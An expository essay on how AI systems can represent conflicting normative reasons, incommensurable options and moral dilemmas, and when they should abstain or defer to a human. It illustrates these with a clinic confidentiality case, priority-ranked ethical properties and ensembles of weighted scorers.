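# Representing conflicting normative reasons in AI systems and when to abstain

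## Reasons, verdicts and abstention

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an option. Reasons conflict when they favour two options and the agent can take only one. AI systems that advise people or act for them often face such conflicts. Philosophers have discussed them since Plato, and since about 1980 logicians and computer scientists have built formal representations of them: numerical scores, priority rankings, default rules that allow exceptions, and graphs of arguments that attack one another. A program can use any of these to compute which option the reasons support. Sometimes the computation singles out no option, and the designers must decide whether the system should pick one anyway, withhold judgement or pass the question to a person.

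The older formal tools, standard logic and decision theory, do not use the ordinary idea that one fact favours an action while another counts against it. As Nair and Horty (2014) observe in *The Logic of Reasons*, standard logic shows which conclusions follow from which premises, and decision theory ranks actions by expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability).

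### A threat told in confidence

Suppose a clinic runs an AI assistant for its patients and has promised them that whatever they tell it stays confidential. One patient tells the assistant that he means to hurt a colleague. The assistant cannot both keep the confidence and warn the colleague. It has a reason to keep the confidence, because the clinic promised to, and a reason to warn her, because she may be hurt.

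Lawyers face a similar conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a defence attorney who learns from her client where a dead body is. Her role obliges her to keep silent, but she may also have a general obligation, one that anybody would have, to tell the family. The entry finds it implausible that one kind of obligation always outweighs the other, since general obligations seem stronger in some cases and role obligations in others.

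### From reasons to a verdict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in defining a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. It distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that actually guide a person. For example, a corrupt finance minister may introduce a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company motivates her but is not a normative reason for the tax. The tax's reduction of child obesity is a normative reason for it, whether or not she cares. Similarly, the training that led an AI assistant to stay silent may fully explain its silence without justifying it.

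Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, so a false belief supplies none. If the patient was joking, there was no danger to warn anyone about, even if a warning seemed sensible at the time. The encyclopedia gives the example of a light switch that, by a freak coincidence, will burn a neighbour when its owner flips it. The owner ought to leave the switch alone given all the facts, but flipping it is fine given what the owner knows. Some philosophers therefore count only facts the agent can access, and others accept two kinds of "ought". An assistant that has read only one message can work out only what it ought to do given that message.

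A *pro tanto* reason (Latin for "to that extent") counts towards a conclusion but can be outweighed by other reasons. The fact that a joke is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a pro tanto reason not to. A verdict is a conclusion about which option is required, permitted or forbidden, all reasons considered. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard course handout on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, distinguishes three layers of facts. The bottom layer contains plain facts, such as that the clinic made a promise or that the patient wrote a message. The middle layer contains facts about what these count for or against, and the top layer contains facts about which action is right or wrong.

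The two arguments in the clinic belong to the middle layer, so both can be sound. In *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s*, Nair calls it a platitude that reasons can conflict, and adopts the working assumption that verdicts about what one ought to do cannot. Some philosophers dispute that assumption because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas, in which every available option violates an obligation that nothing overrides.

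### Outweighing, rebutting and undercutting

In an example from Nair and Horty, you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. The reason to rescue Max outweighs the reason to meet Emma, but both are real reasons.

Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) defines two kinds of defeater, and most later work builds on these definitions. If P is a reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that red lamps are shining on it removes this support, since red light can make things of other colours look red. But this information gives no reason to think that the object is some other colour.

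Outweighing is then rebuttal by a stronger reason. Two reasons of equal strength can rebut each other without either outweighing the other. Nair and Horty call a reason "rebutted" only when it has lost to a stronger one. Pollock's wider usage is more convenient here because it lets us record that two reasons oppose each other before we know which is stronger. In the clinic, the promise and the danger favour opposite actions, so they rebut each other, but the facts of the case do not include which is stronger.

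Either argument could also be undercut. One of Dancy's examples in the handout is a promise given under duress, which he thinks provides no reason to do what one promised. If the patient had forced the clinic into its promise by threatening a receptionist, there would be no argument for silence to oppose the argument for warning. The argument for warning would be undercut if the assistant learned that the patient was pasting in lines from a play he was rehearsing. His words would no longer support the conclusion that he means harm, though nothing would show that he is harmless. Evidence that he and the colleague had made peace would be a rebuttal, because it bears directly on whether he means to hurt her.

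The handout also replies to Dancy that the full reason may always have been "I promised freely", in which case a coerced promise never supplied it. For a programmer, the choice between the two views is a choice between a short rule with a separate exception and a longer rule that includes the condition.

Whether a reason has been outweighed or undercut affects what the agent owes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas cites W. D. Ross's view that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee somehow. By the same reasoning, a clinic that rightly warned the colleague might owe the patient an explanation, but it would owe him much less if he had extorted the promise.

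Three complications are common. First, a fact may weaken a reason without removing it, as when a witness turns out to have poor eyesight. Second, an undercutter can itself be defeated. If Rachael reports that Eric is unreliable, and Susan then reports that Rachael is unreliable, Eric's testimony counts again. Third, Pollock held that an undercutter must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, while Horty drops this condition. The two views could disagree about whether an anonymous note claiming that the patient's message was a hoax undercuts the reason the message provides.

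A related idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his example, Colin is choosing a school for his son and has promised his wife to consider only the boy's interests. The promise is a reason to leave certain other reasons, such as the cost, out of the decision, and Raz called this an exclusionary reason. Nair and Horty interpret it as undercutting applied to action, while Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, contrasts the two. There is some case for distinguishing them, because the school's cost still seems to be a good reason even though Colin has promised to ignore it.

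### What the reasons can yield

Once a system has considered all the reasons, five results are possible.

| Result | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| One required option | The assistant must warn the colleague |
| Several permitted options | It may warn her and it may keep the confidence |
| A requirement to do one or the other | It must warn her or keep the confidence; telling some third person, which does neither, is forbidden |
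| No permitted option | Warning is wrong and keeping the confidence is wrong |
| No verdict | Nothing follows about what it may or must do |

The third result looks like the second, but a case from Nair separates them. Mary has promised to have breakfast with Jeff downtown and with Scott at the beach. The promises are equally important, and she cannot keep both. If verdicts never conflict, it cannot be true both that she ought to meet Jeff and that she ought to meet Scott. But she does something wrong if she eats at home. Nair concludes that she ought to meet one or the other. This is a full verdict, even though it leaves her to choose between them. With the joke, by contrast, you may either tell it or keep quiet if neither reason defeats the other, according to the encyclopedia. Those are the only options, so nothing is forbidden.

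The fourth result is also a verdict, namely that every option is forbidden. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma and disagree about whether any exist. Some who deny that they exist would replace this result with the third and require the agent to do one or the other.

Only the last row contains no verdict. Thomas E. Hill, Jr. calls it a "gap" when a moral theory has no way, even in principle, of determining what an agent should do. One suspected source is incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. A gap is easy to confuse with the second result because neither settles which option to take, but the second result permits the system to take either option and a gap does not.

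### Declining to judge

Abstention is declining to give a verdict on a question one could have answered. A procedure that finishes without reaching a verdict has not abstained, because it had none to withhold. A language model can nearly always name an option, so it can usually abstain.

Machine-learning researchers use "abstention" more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query, and includes expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions, several perspectives offered without a preference, and refusals due to potential harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests language models on unanswerable questions. Its automated judge counts a reply as abstention if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know", expresses high uncertainty, or objects to the question itself, but not if it answers directly without enough caveats. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*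 (2026) is closer to the narrow sense, defining abstention as refraining from a definitive answer when a query "cannot be reliably resolved".

These definitions suit the study of factual questions, but when reasons conflict they group together behaviours that need separating. If the patient asks for the colleague's home address and the assistant refuses, it has reached the verdict that helping him is forbidden. If the assistant concludes that she should probably be warned but adds that it is unsure, it has hedged by giving a verdict with reduced confidence. Deferral is a form of abstention in which the assistant gives no verdict and hands the question to a named person or body, such as the clinic's duty doctor. General advice to "speak to a professional" is not deferral, because it doesn't hand the question to anyone in particular.

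Inaction is often mistaken for abstention. Pollock distinguishes the two with a pair of examples. In the first, someone must choose between two picnic sites, and the reasons for each are equally strong. Picking at random is reasonable because either site is better than having no picnic. In the second, the evidence equally supports two diagnoses. Choosing a treatment at random is unreasonable because neither disease may be serious if left alone, while treatment for the wrong one could gravely harm the patient. In both cases the agent should withhold belief about which alternative is favoured, but only in the second should it hold back from acting. On Pollock's view, a reasoning system should therefore handle the question of what to believe separately from the question of what to do.

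In the clinic case, too, an assistant that gives no verdict and sends no message has in practice kept the confidence. The colleague goes to work unwarned, just as she would if the assistant had judged that silence was required.

### Where a system can stop

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides a machine's moral decision-making into three stages. The machine starts with a finite set of options *A* in a context *c*, and a set *F* of factors that might be relevant. In the first stage, moral evaluation, it identifies the factors that matter morally for each option and gives the option a standing that can be compared with those of the others. In the second, moral assessment, it sorts the options and returns the set of permitted ones. In the third, moral decision, it selects from that set and acts. A verdict, as defined above, is the output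 of the second stage.

Their worked example is a content moderator deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Three factors matter: the photograph shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Censoring is favourable on the first, neutral on the second and unfavourable on the third. Leaving the post up is unfavourable on the first and favourable on the other two. If the system counts favourable marks, censoring gets one and leaving the post up gets two. If it uses only the most decisive factor for each option, and the designer takes these to be the photograph's historical status for censoring and the child's nudity for leaving the post up, both options come out negative. The result depends just as much on the rule for permission. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permitted, but if any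 unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is. The designer's choice of rule therefore moves the same case from the first row of the table to the fourth.

Conflict and uncertainty can arise at any stage. During evaluation, the clinic's assistant may be unsure what the message shows about the patient's intentions, which Baum and Slavkovik call descriptive uncertainty. It may also be unsure whether a promise of confidentiality covers threats, which is moral uncertainty. During assessment, it may have identified both reasons but have no agreed way to turn them into a permission. If it finds both options permitted, it still has to choose between them at the decision stage.

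Where an assistant stops determines what it leaves to a human. An assistant that stops after evaluation can tell a doctor about the promise and the danger without saying which should prevail. It has abstained if it could have gone on. An assistant that finishes the assessment, concludes that a warning is required and leaves a human to send it has given a verdict but not acted on it. When no option is permitted, Baum and Slavkovik allow the assistant to fall back on taking the least objectionable option, seeking human input, or deferring action, by which they mean postponing it. Seeking human input at this point resembles deferring to a human, but the assistant has already judged that every option is wrong, so it asks the person a different question, namely what to do when every option is wrong.

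## Why reasons can fail to settle a choice

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in Britain, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. He had strong reasons both to leave and to stay, and philosophers still argue about what made his choice hard.

At least five causes can leave a choice open, and they call for different responses. For instance, more research helps an agent that lacks facts, but not one whose options are exactly equal.

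| Cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Would more facts about the situation settle the choice? | The student doesn't know whether he can reach Britain |
| Uncertainty about what matters | With the facts fixed, would the answer to a moral question settle it? | He doesn't know whether his duty to his mother outweighs his duty to fight |
| Exact equality | Does any improvement to one option, however small, make it the better one? | Two equally safe boats leave for Britain on the same night |
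| Incommensurable options | With nothing left to find out, can one option improve slightly and still not be better? | He knows what each choice would achieve and finds neither better, even if the crossing becomes a little safer |
| Moral dilemma | Does every option violate an obligation that nothing overrides? | He owes it to his mother to stay and to his country to go, and neither obligation gives way |

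When reasons are exactly equal, and in some dilemmas, the agent still has a verdict, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. An agent that lacks facts may be unable to reach a verdict even though one exists.

People disagree about which row the student belongs in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about the consequences. On their view, he should go if he is sure to help defeat the Germans, and stay if he would make almost no difference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks the student would still find it hard to weigh one against the other even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would gain from his staying.

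### The small improvement argument

The main argument that incommensurable options exist compares an option with a slightly better version of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it back to decision theorists of the 1950s. For Sartre's student it runs as follows:

1. Staying is neither better nor worse than leaving.
2. Leaving by a slightly safer route is better than leaving by the original route.
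3. Leaving by the slightly safer route is not better than staying.
4. Therefore staying and leaving are not equally good either.

If two bags weigh the same, adding a coin to one makes it heavier than the other. Likewise, if staying and leaving were equally good, the safer route would make leaving better than staying, but this contradicts premise 3.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute because the two crossings differ only in safety. Premises 1 and 3 rest on judgement, and one option may be better even though the student cannot tell.

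Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a case in which ignorance is implausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. Because a critic could still hold that ignorance explains weightier cases, Chang also describes a committee that must judge which of two philosophers has shown more talent in their writing. After long study, its members conclude that neither has. Anyone who thinks they are wrong has to explain why careful people so often make this mistake.

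Chang also gives a version that does not depend on judging a particular pair. It compares two very different careers as the salary of one changes. That career is better if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough. The argument assumes that a one-dollar raise can never take it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make that career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and a one-dollar raise would take it from worse to better.

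The assumption about the dollar resembles the assumption that losing one hair never makes someone bald, which leads to absurd conclusions because "bald" is vague. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness, but some still suspect that it does. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the objection that the argument cannot distinguish options that do not compare from options whose comparison is merely vague.

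### Ignorance, parity or vagueness

Epistemicists hold that either one of the student's options is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody can tell which. On this view, options are never incommensurable and only seem so because we don't know how they compare.

Joseph Raz concluded instead that some options are incomparable. In his example, someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Either choice is justified, because there are reasons for both. Raz also thought that refusing to compare is part of some relationships, which he used to explain why most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

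Chang thinks that options like these are comparable. She proposes a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, so the argument probably fails in the same way as the sorites argument about baldness. Comparability matters to Chang because she holds that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable.

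Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that vagueness explains all these cases. If we compare a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple, some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and some are borderline. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Broome applies this to "better". Leaving is definitely better than staying if the crossing to Britain is easy, and definitely worse if it is nearly hopeless. For crossings in between, it is neither true nor false that leaving is better, whereas Raz and Chang would say that it is false.

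Broome once relied on the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is no better than X, then Y is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is borderline. Applied to France and Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Applied to France and China, it implies that China is definitely better, and so that France is definitely not large, contradicting the first result. Broome accepts the counterexample but considers it contrived, and he now puts more weight on a puzzle about repeated choices.

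Suppose the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route today, and he stays. By tomorrow that route has closed, so he can stay or leave by a more dangerous one, and he leaves. He has never taken the worse of his two options, yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have had the safe one. On Broome's view, however one makes "better" precise, either the safe crossing was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous crossing. So one of his choices was wrong, even if nothing determines which. If staying were definitely neither better nor worse than either crossing, Broome argues, the student might have done nothing wrong. Chang replies to the vagueness view that stipulation cannot settle a hard case, because after someone arbitrarily declares how two options compare, how they actually compare remains an open question.

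In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) define value comparisons in terms of permissible preference rankings. Most comparisons involve several criteria, and there is usually a range of acceptable ways to weight them, each of which produces a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking, and the two are equal if they tie in every one. If the rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable. Incommensurability therefore comes in degrees, and an option that ranks higher in nearly all the rankings is "almost better". For example, it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier with Einstein and Chopin, and easy with Einstein and Salieri.

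These views differ on what the student may choose. If the epistemicists are right, one of his options may be wrong and he cannot find out which. Raz and Chang would let him choose either, though Chang objects to tossing a coin. On Broome's view, at most one of the two is definitely permissible.

### Moral dilemmas

Incommensurability concerns the value of options, while a dilemma concerns obligations, and each can occur without the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi concentration camp guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die, saying both will die if she refuses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the two outcomes may be equally bad, so her dilemma does not require incommensurable options. Conversely, Wang finds a holiday in Lisbon incommensurable with one in Barcelona, since Lisbon is cheaper and Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings, but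 nobody does wrong by going to either.

Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus used people's feelings after a choice as evidence that moral dilemmas exist. Sartre's student will probably feel guilty about his mother if he leaves to fight, and about not fighting if he stays, and the guilt seems appropriate in both cases. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

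Critics reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret, and that insisting the student should feel guilt already assumes he did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain without believing that she did wrong. Guilt can also make sense in someone who is blameless. If a careful driver kills a boy who sleds under his car, most people would understand his guilt and would find it strange if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about. These replies remove one argument for dilemmas, but they do not show that dilemmas don't exist.

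The main argument against dilemmas comes from logic. In a dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. These claims are consistent by themselves, but they become contradictory once we add two common principles. The first is that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can". Together, the principles imply that the agent can do both, which contradicts the claim that she cannot. Williams rejected the first principle, and other defenders of dilemmas rejected the second.

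A second derivation is harder to avoid. Since doing B rules out doing A, an agent who ought to do B ought not to do A. That makes A both obligatory and forbidden, which most logics of obligation exclude, although Horty's logic of conflicting oughts offers a way to avoid this. The choice of logic matters for a programmer because a system that contains either pair of principles cannot record a dilemma without contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

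Marcus argued that rules can produce dilemmas without being incoherent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence attorney's duties of confidentiality and of candour to the court conflict when a client commits perjury, but they would not conflict in a world where no client did. The duties are therefore consistent, but their consistency doesn't settle what the attorney should do when a client commits perjury.

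People who deny that dilemmas exist usually say that the agent is only required to take one option or the other. This is natural when someone can save only one of two drowning people, since few would call rescuing either one wrong. It is less convincing for Sophie, because each of her options seems forbidden.

### What an optimising system misses

Wang finds two problems with how AI agents handle hard choices. The identification problem is that agents cannot recognise incommensurable options. The resolution problem is that even an agent that recognised them could not settle the choice by deliberating, as people sometimes do. Wang mainly criticises systems that optimise for several objectives at once, such as the planner in a self-driving car, which trades off safety, comfort and progress.

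Many of these systems use a weighted sum. Engineers give each objective a weight, and the system chooses the option with the best total. For any two totals, either one is higher or they are equal, so the system cannot represent incommensurable options.

A Pareto front requires no weights. It contains every option that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Bertsimas and colleagues used one to study the allocation of donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies and identified those that others beat, leaving policymakers to choose among the rest. But two options can both be on the front even when the choice between them is easy. Wang's extreme example is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The front also does not distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. Three apples and four oranges may be on the front along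 with one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper is indifferent between the two bundles or finds them incommensurable.

Another candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. A model that gives two options 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 10–90 split gives about 0.47 bits. High entropy is not enough to identify a hard choice, because exact equality and plain uncertainty also produce it.

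Language models complicate the argument, because they readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model recommending Lisbon or Barcelona is playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and has no objectives of its own at stake. That claim is open to dispute, especially for agents that carry out the choice themselves. Wang argues more convincingly that economics-style experiments on language models cannot show that a model finds two options incommensurable, because they assume that it either prefers one or is indifferent.

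Three problems follow for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Wang calls the most important one the blockage problem. Suppose ethicists agree on which values matter, and agree that no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct. A system that requires an exact rate cannot represent their view, even though they are neither uncertain nor divided.

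The unreliability problem concerns training data. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating, and the booking doesn't show which. Developers could let data labelers mark options as incommensurable, but Wang doubts that most labelers could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public.

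The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as they would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had decided easily. This seems the weakest of the three problems, since Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them even though it can't identify hard choices either.

Chang and Bryce Goodman had already argued that current AI leaves no room for hard choices, and Chang proposed that a machine facing one should halt and await human input. Wang accepts their diagnosis but criticises the argument for it. Chang does not specify what kind of AI she means, and Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning. Neither deals with language models that can discuss hard choices at length. Chang also assumes that machines should recognise hard choices, without saying what goes wrong if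 they don't. Finally, she defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons, but Wang argues that no machine responds to reasons. This criticism is less persuasive, because a designer can assess a system's choices against the reasons that bear on them even if the system doesn't respond to those reasons.

### Scoring with several sets of weights

Wang's own proposal builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz. The agent would have several scoring functions with slightly different weights, and would treat one option as better only if all the functions agreed. Wang does not test the idea, but a small calculation shows how it would work.

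Suppose option A scores 8 on one value and 4 on another, while B scores 4 and 8. Three scorers give the first value weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and give the rest to the second.

| Weight on the first value | A = (8, 4) | Improved A = (8.4, 4) | B = (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.76 | 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.20 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.64 | 5.60 |

At first, one scorer ranks A higher, one ranks B higher, and one scores them equally. After the small improvement to A, two rank A higher, but the scorer with weight 0.4 still ranks B higher. The scorers still disagree, as they should if the options are incommensurable. A system with only the 0.5 scorer would have treated the options as equal at first, then ranked A higher after the improvement.

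With these numbers, a scorer with weight *w* prefers A exactly when *w* times A's first value is more than 4. The 0.4 scorer switches to A when that value passes 10, so all three prefer A above 10. All three prefer B when the value is below about 6.67.

Designers need to compare the options one scorer at a time. If the system kept only each option's range of scores, it would store 5.6 to 6.4 for A and 5.76 to 6.64 for improved A. The overlap between these ranges would hide that every scorer puts improved A above A. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent options that are on a par.

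Comparing options scorer by scorer also helps with a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Let improved B be (4, 8.4), and consider two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives improved A on heads and improved B on tails. The second gives plain B on heads and plain A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are incommensurable, so it is hard to say why the first gamble is better. Hare nevertheless argues that we should take it. The ensemble also ranks the first gamble higher, because all three scorers give it an average of 6.2, against 6.0 for the second.

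Two options can rank equally under every weight in a range only if they score the same on both values. This method would therefore classify a shopper's choice between two different bundles of fruit as hard, even if the shopper is indifferent between them. The designer could avoid this by using a single weight instead of a range, but then no choice would ever count as hard.

The sharp boundary is also awkward. The ensemble ranks neither option as better when A's first value is 9.99 but ranks A as better when it is 10.01, although nothing about the values themselves seems to change at that point. If "better" is vague, as Broome says, the boundary should be blurred. Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees partly solve this problem. With 21 scorers whose weights run from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01, 13 rank A higher when its first value is 8.4, and 18 do when it is 9.5. The system could report these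 proportions, although they depend on how the designer has spaced the weights.

An agent cannot safely act as if "almost better" meant "better". Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three rankings, listed from best to worst as 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three rankings put option 2 above 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. An agent that followed the majority at each step would move from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, although all three rankings put 4 below 1. Weighted scorers can produce this pattern with three or more values, but not with two, because the scorer with the middle weight then belongs to every majority.

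Whoever sets the range of weights decides which choices count as hard. If the weights run from 0.49 to 0.51, all the scorers prefer A when its first value is 8.4, and the conflict in the table disappears. If they run from 0.3 to 0.7, A's first value must pass 13.3 before all the scorers agree. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, regard such decisions as political, because the people a system affects have different interests and unequal power. They want developers to set up channels for those people to object to the design. In the clinic described earlier, patients might want a range that favours confidentiality, and the colleague under threat would surely want a different one.

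The scores also cannot show why the scorers disagree. The table would look the same if exactly one of the three weights were correct and the developers did not know which. Wang contrasts the ensemble, which assumes that no single weight is correct, with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct. Someone has to decide which assumption fits, perhaps by asking whether more evidence or argument would narrow the range. If it would, the disagreement reflects uncertainty, and methods for acting under moral uncertainty apply. The ensemble applies its designers' judgement about which weights are permissible but cannot check it.

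### Choosing once the conflict is known

Wang lists three options for an agent that has identified a hard choice: it can defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice. To resolve it, the agent must form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If Sartre's student had resolved his choice by deciding to fight, he would also have changed who he was, which he would not have done by tossing a coin.

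Wang argues that no known AI system can do this, because none can revise its own objectives as people can. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but under rules that humans wrote for human purposes. It is also unclear whether developers should want systems to do more. An agent that could change its objectives might change them for the worse, and people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

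Deferring to a human is not always practical either. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. That leaves arbitrary picking, which Wang accepts for choices like the one between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for choices like the student's. Broome points out that a rational agent can choose without believing that either option is better. Buridan's ass was irrational because it could not choose, and it died as a result.

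An agent that picks arbitrarily needs to remember what it picked. Suppose it tosses a coin between A and B today and takes A. Tomorrow it tosses again, between A and a worse version of B that scores (4, 7.8), and takes the worse B. Today's choice is a mistake according to the 0.4 scorer, and tomorrow's is a mistake according to the other two, so the agent makes a mistake under every permissible set of weights. It could have avoided this by keeping to its first pick, without forming a preference between A and B.

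## Weighing reasons by scores and priority rankings

The simplest numerical method gives each reason one weight, adds up the weights for each option, and permits an option unless the reasons for another weigh more. Suppose the designer of the clinic's assistant gives the danger to the colleague a weight of 60 and the promise of confidentiality a weight of 40. The assistant must then warn her. If both weights were 50, it could either warn her or keep the promise.

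Chris Tucker calls this model Single Scale in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons* (2020) and sets out its assumptions. Each reason has its weight before anyone reaches a verdict, and the verdict depends only on the relative weights. A reason for one option counts equally against the other. Designers usually also assume that weights can be summed. Comparing pros with cons also requires a common scale of importance, as *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) stresses. Without one, nobody could say that a strong pro outweighs a weaker con.

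### Strict priorities

When weights are added together, enough small reasons outweigh a large one. Three minor conveniences with a weight of 25 each would together outweigh the danger to the colleague. A designer can prevent this by ranking the reasons and having the system choose between options based on the highest-ranked reason on which they differ.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose building machine-checkable ethical properties into the development of AI systems, and they demonstrate the reasoning with a short program in C. Each property has a priority and a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. Their illustrative list puts protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, autonomy at 70, non-manipulation at 60, truthfulness at 50, privacy at 40 and commitments at 30. Non-discrimination is a hard constraint. The program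 compares two actions as follows:

1. If only one of them violates a hard constraint, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, the program counts each action's violations at every priority level.
3. It goes down from the highest level to the first one where the counts differ, and the action with fewer violations there wins.
4. If the counts are the same at every level, it reports that the choice is underdetermined.

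In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, and lying violates truthfulness. The program chooses the lie at level 100, although no rule permits lying to save a life. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, which is useful if the agent later owes someone an explanation.

In the clinic, silence would violate one property, the one about serious harm, while a warning would violate two, those about privacy and commitments. The program still chooses the warning. The priorities express only an order, so a priority of 100 does not mean "twice as important as 50".

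Drechsler and Plump's program checks hard constraints before anything else, including the protection of life. It rightly rejects their example of an action that discriminates to avoid a minor inconvenience. But with their list, it would also let someone die rather than use a discriminatory criterion to save them. A designer could make the protection of life a hard constraint too, but then no action would be admissible in some situations.

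The yes-or-no tests also discard information. Suppose one action endangers a hundred people, while another endangers one person and involves a lie, and the two are otherwise alike. Each violates the protection of life once, so the program compares them on truthfulness next and picks the action that endangers a hundred people. Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds and quantitative risk as possible extensions, and an assistant that handled real emergencies would need something like these.

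### Ties and incommensurable options

Drechsler and Plump want the program to report ties, because an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". After a tie, another part of the system can ask a human, add properties, or choose on non-ethical grounds. Developers can also review the tied cases and turn them into training examples.

A tie in this ranking is not the same as incommensurability. Suppose a designer gives truthfulness and privacy the same priority. Option A reveals a private fact, option B involves a lie, and each also breaks a small commitment, so the program reports a tie. If we replace A with A+, a version that keeps the commitment, A+ beats B at level 30. But if revealing the fact and lying were incommensurable, keeping one small commitment should not settle the choice.

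No choice of priorities avoids this. Incommensurability requires that A+ be better than A while B is neither better nor worse than either. In the program, B is neither better nor worse than another option only if the two have the same counts at every level. B would therefore need the same counts as both A and A+, but then A and A+ would have the same counts, and A+ would not be better. A single weighted score fails for the same reason, which is why the previous section used an ensemble of weightings.

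Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid and suggest partial orders as an alternative. Without a partial order, a system that consults a human only after a tie will do so too rarely, because it will confidently choose between incommensurable options.

### Two kinds of weight

People are often free to choose among several options. You may go on reading, do the dishes or get some exercise, even though the reasons for all three are unlikely to weigh exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* points out that exact ties are too fragile to explain this freedom, because a slight change in the reasons would break them. Weighing reasons by a single score would therefore turn nearly every free choice into a requirement to take the highest-scoring option.

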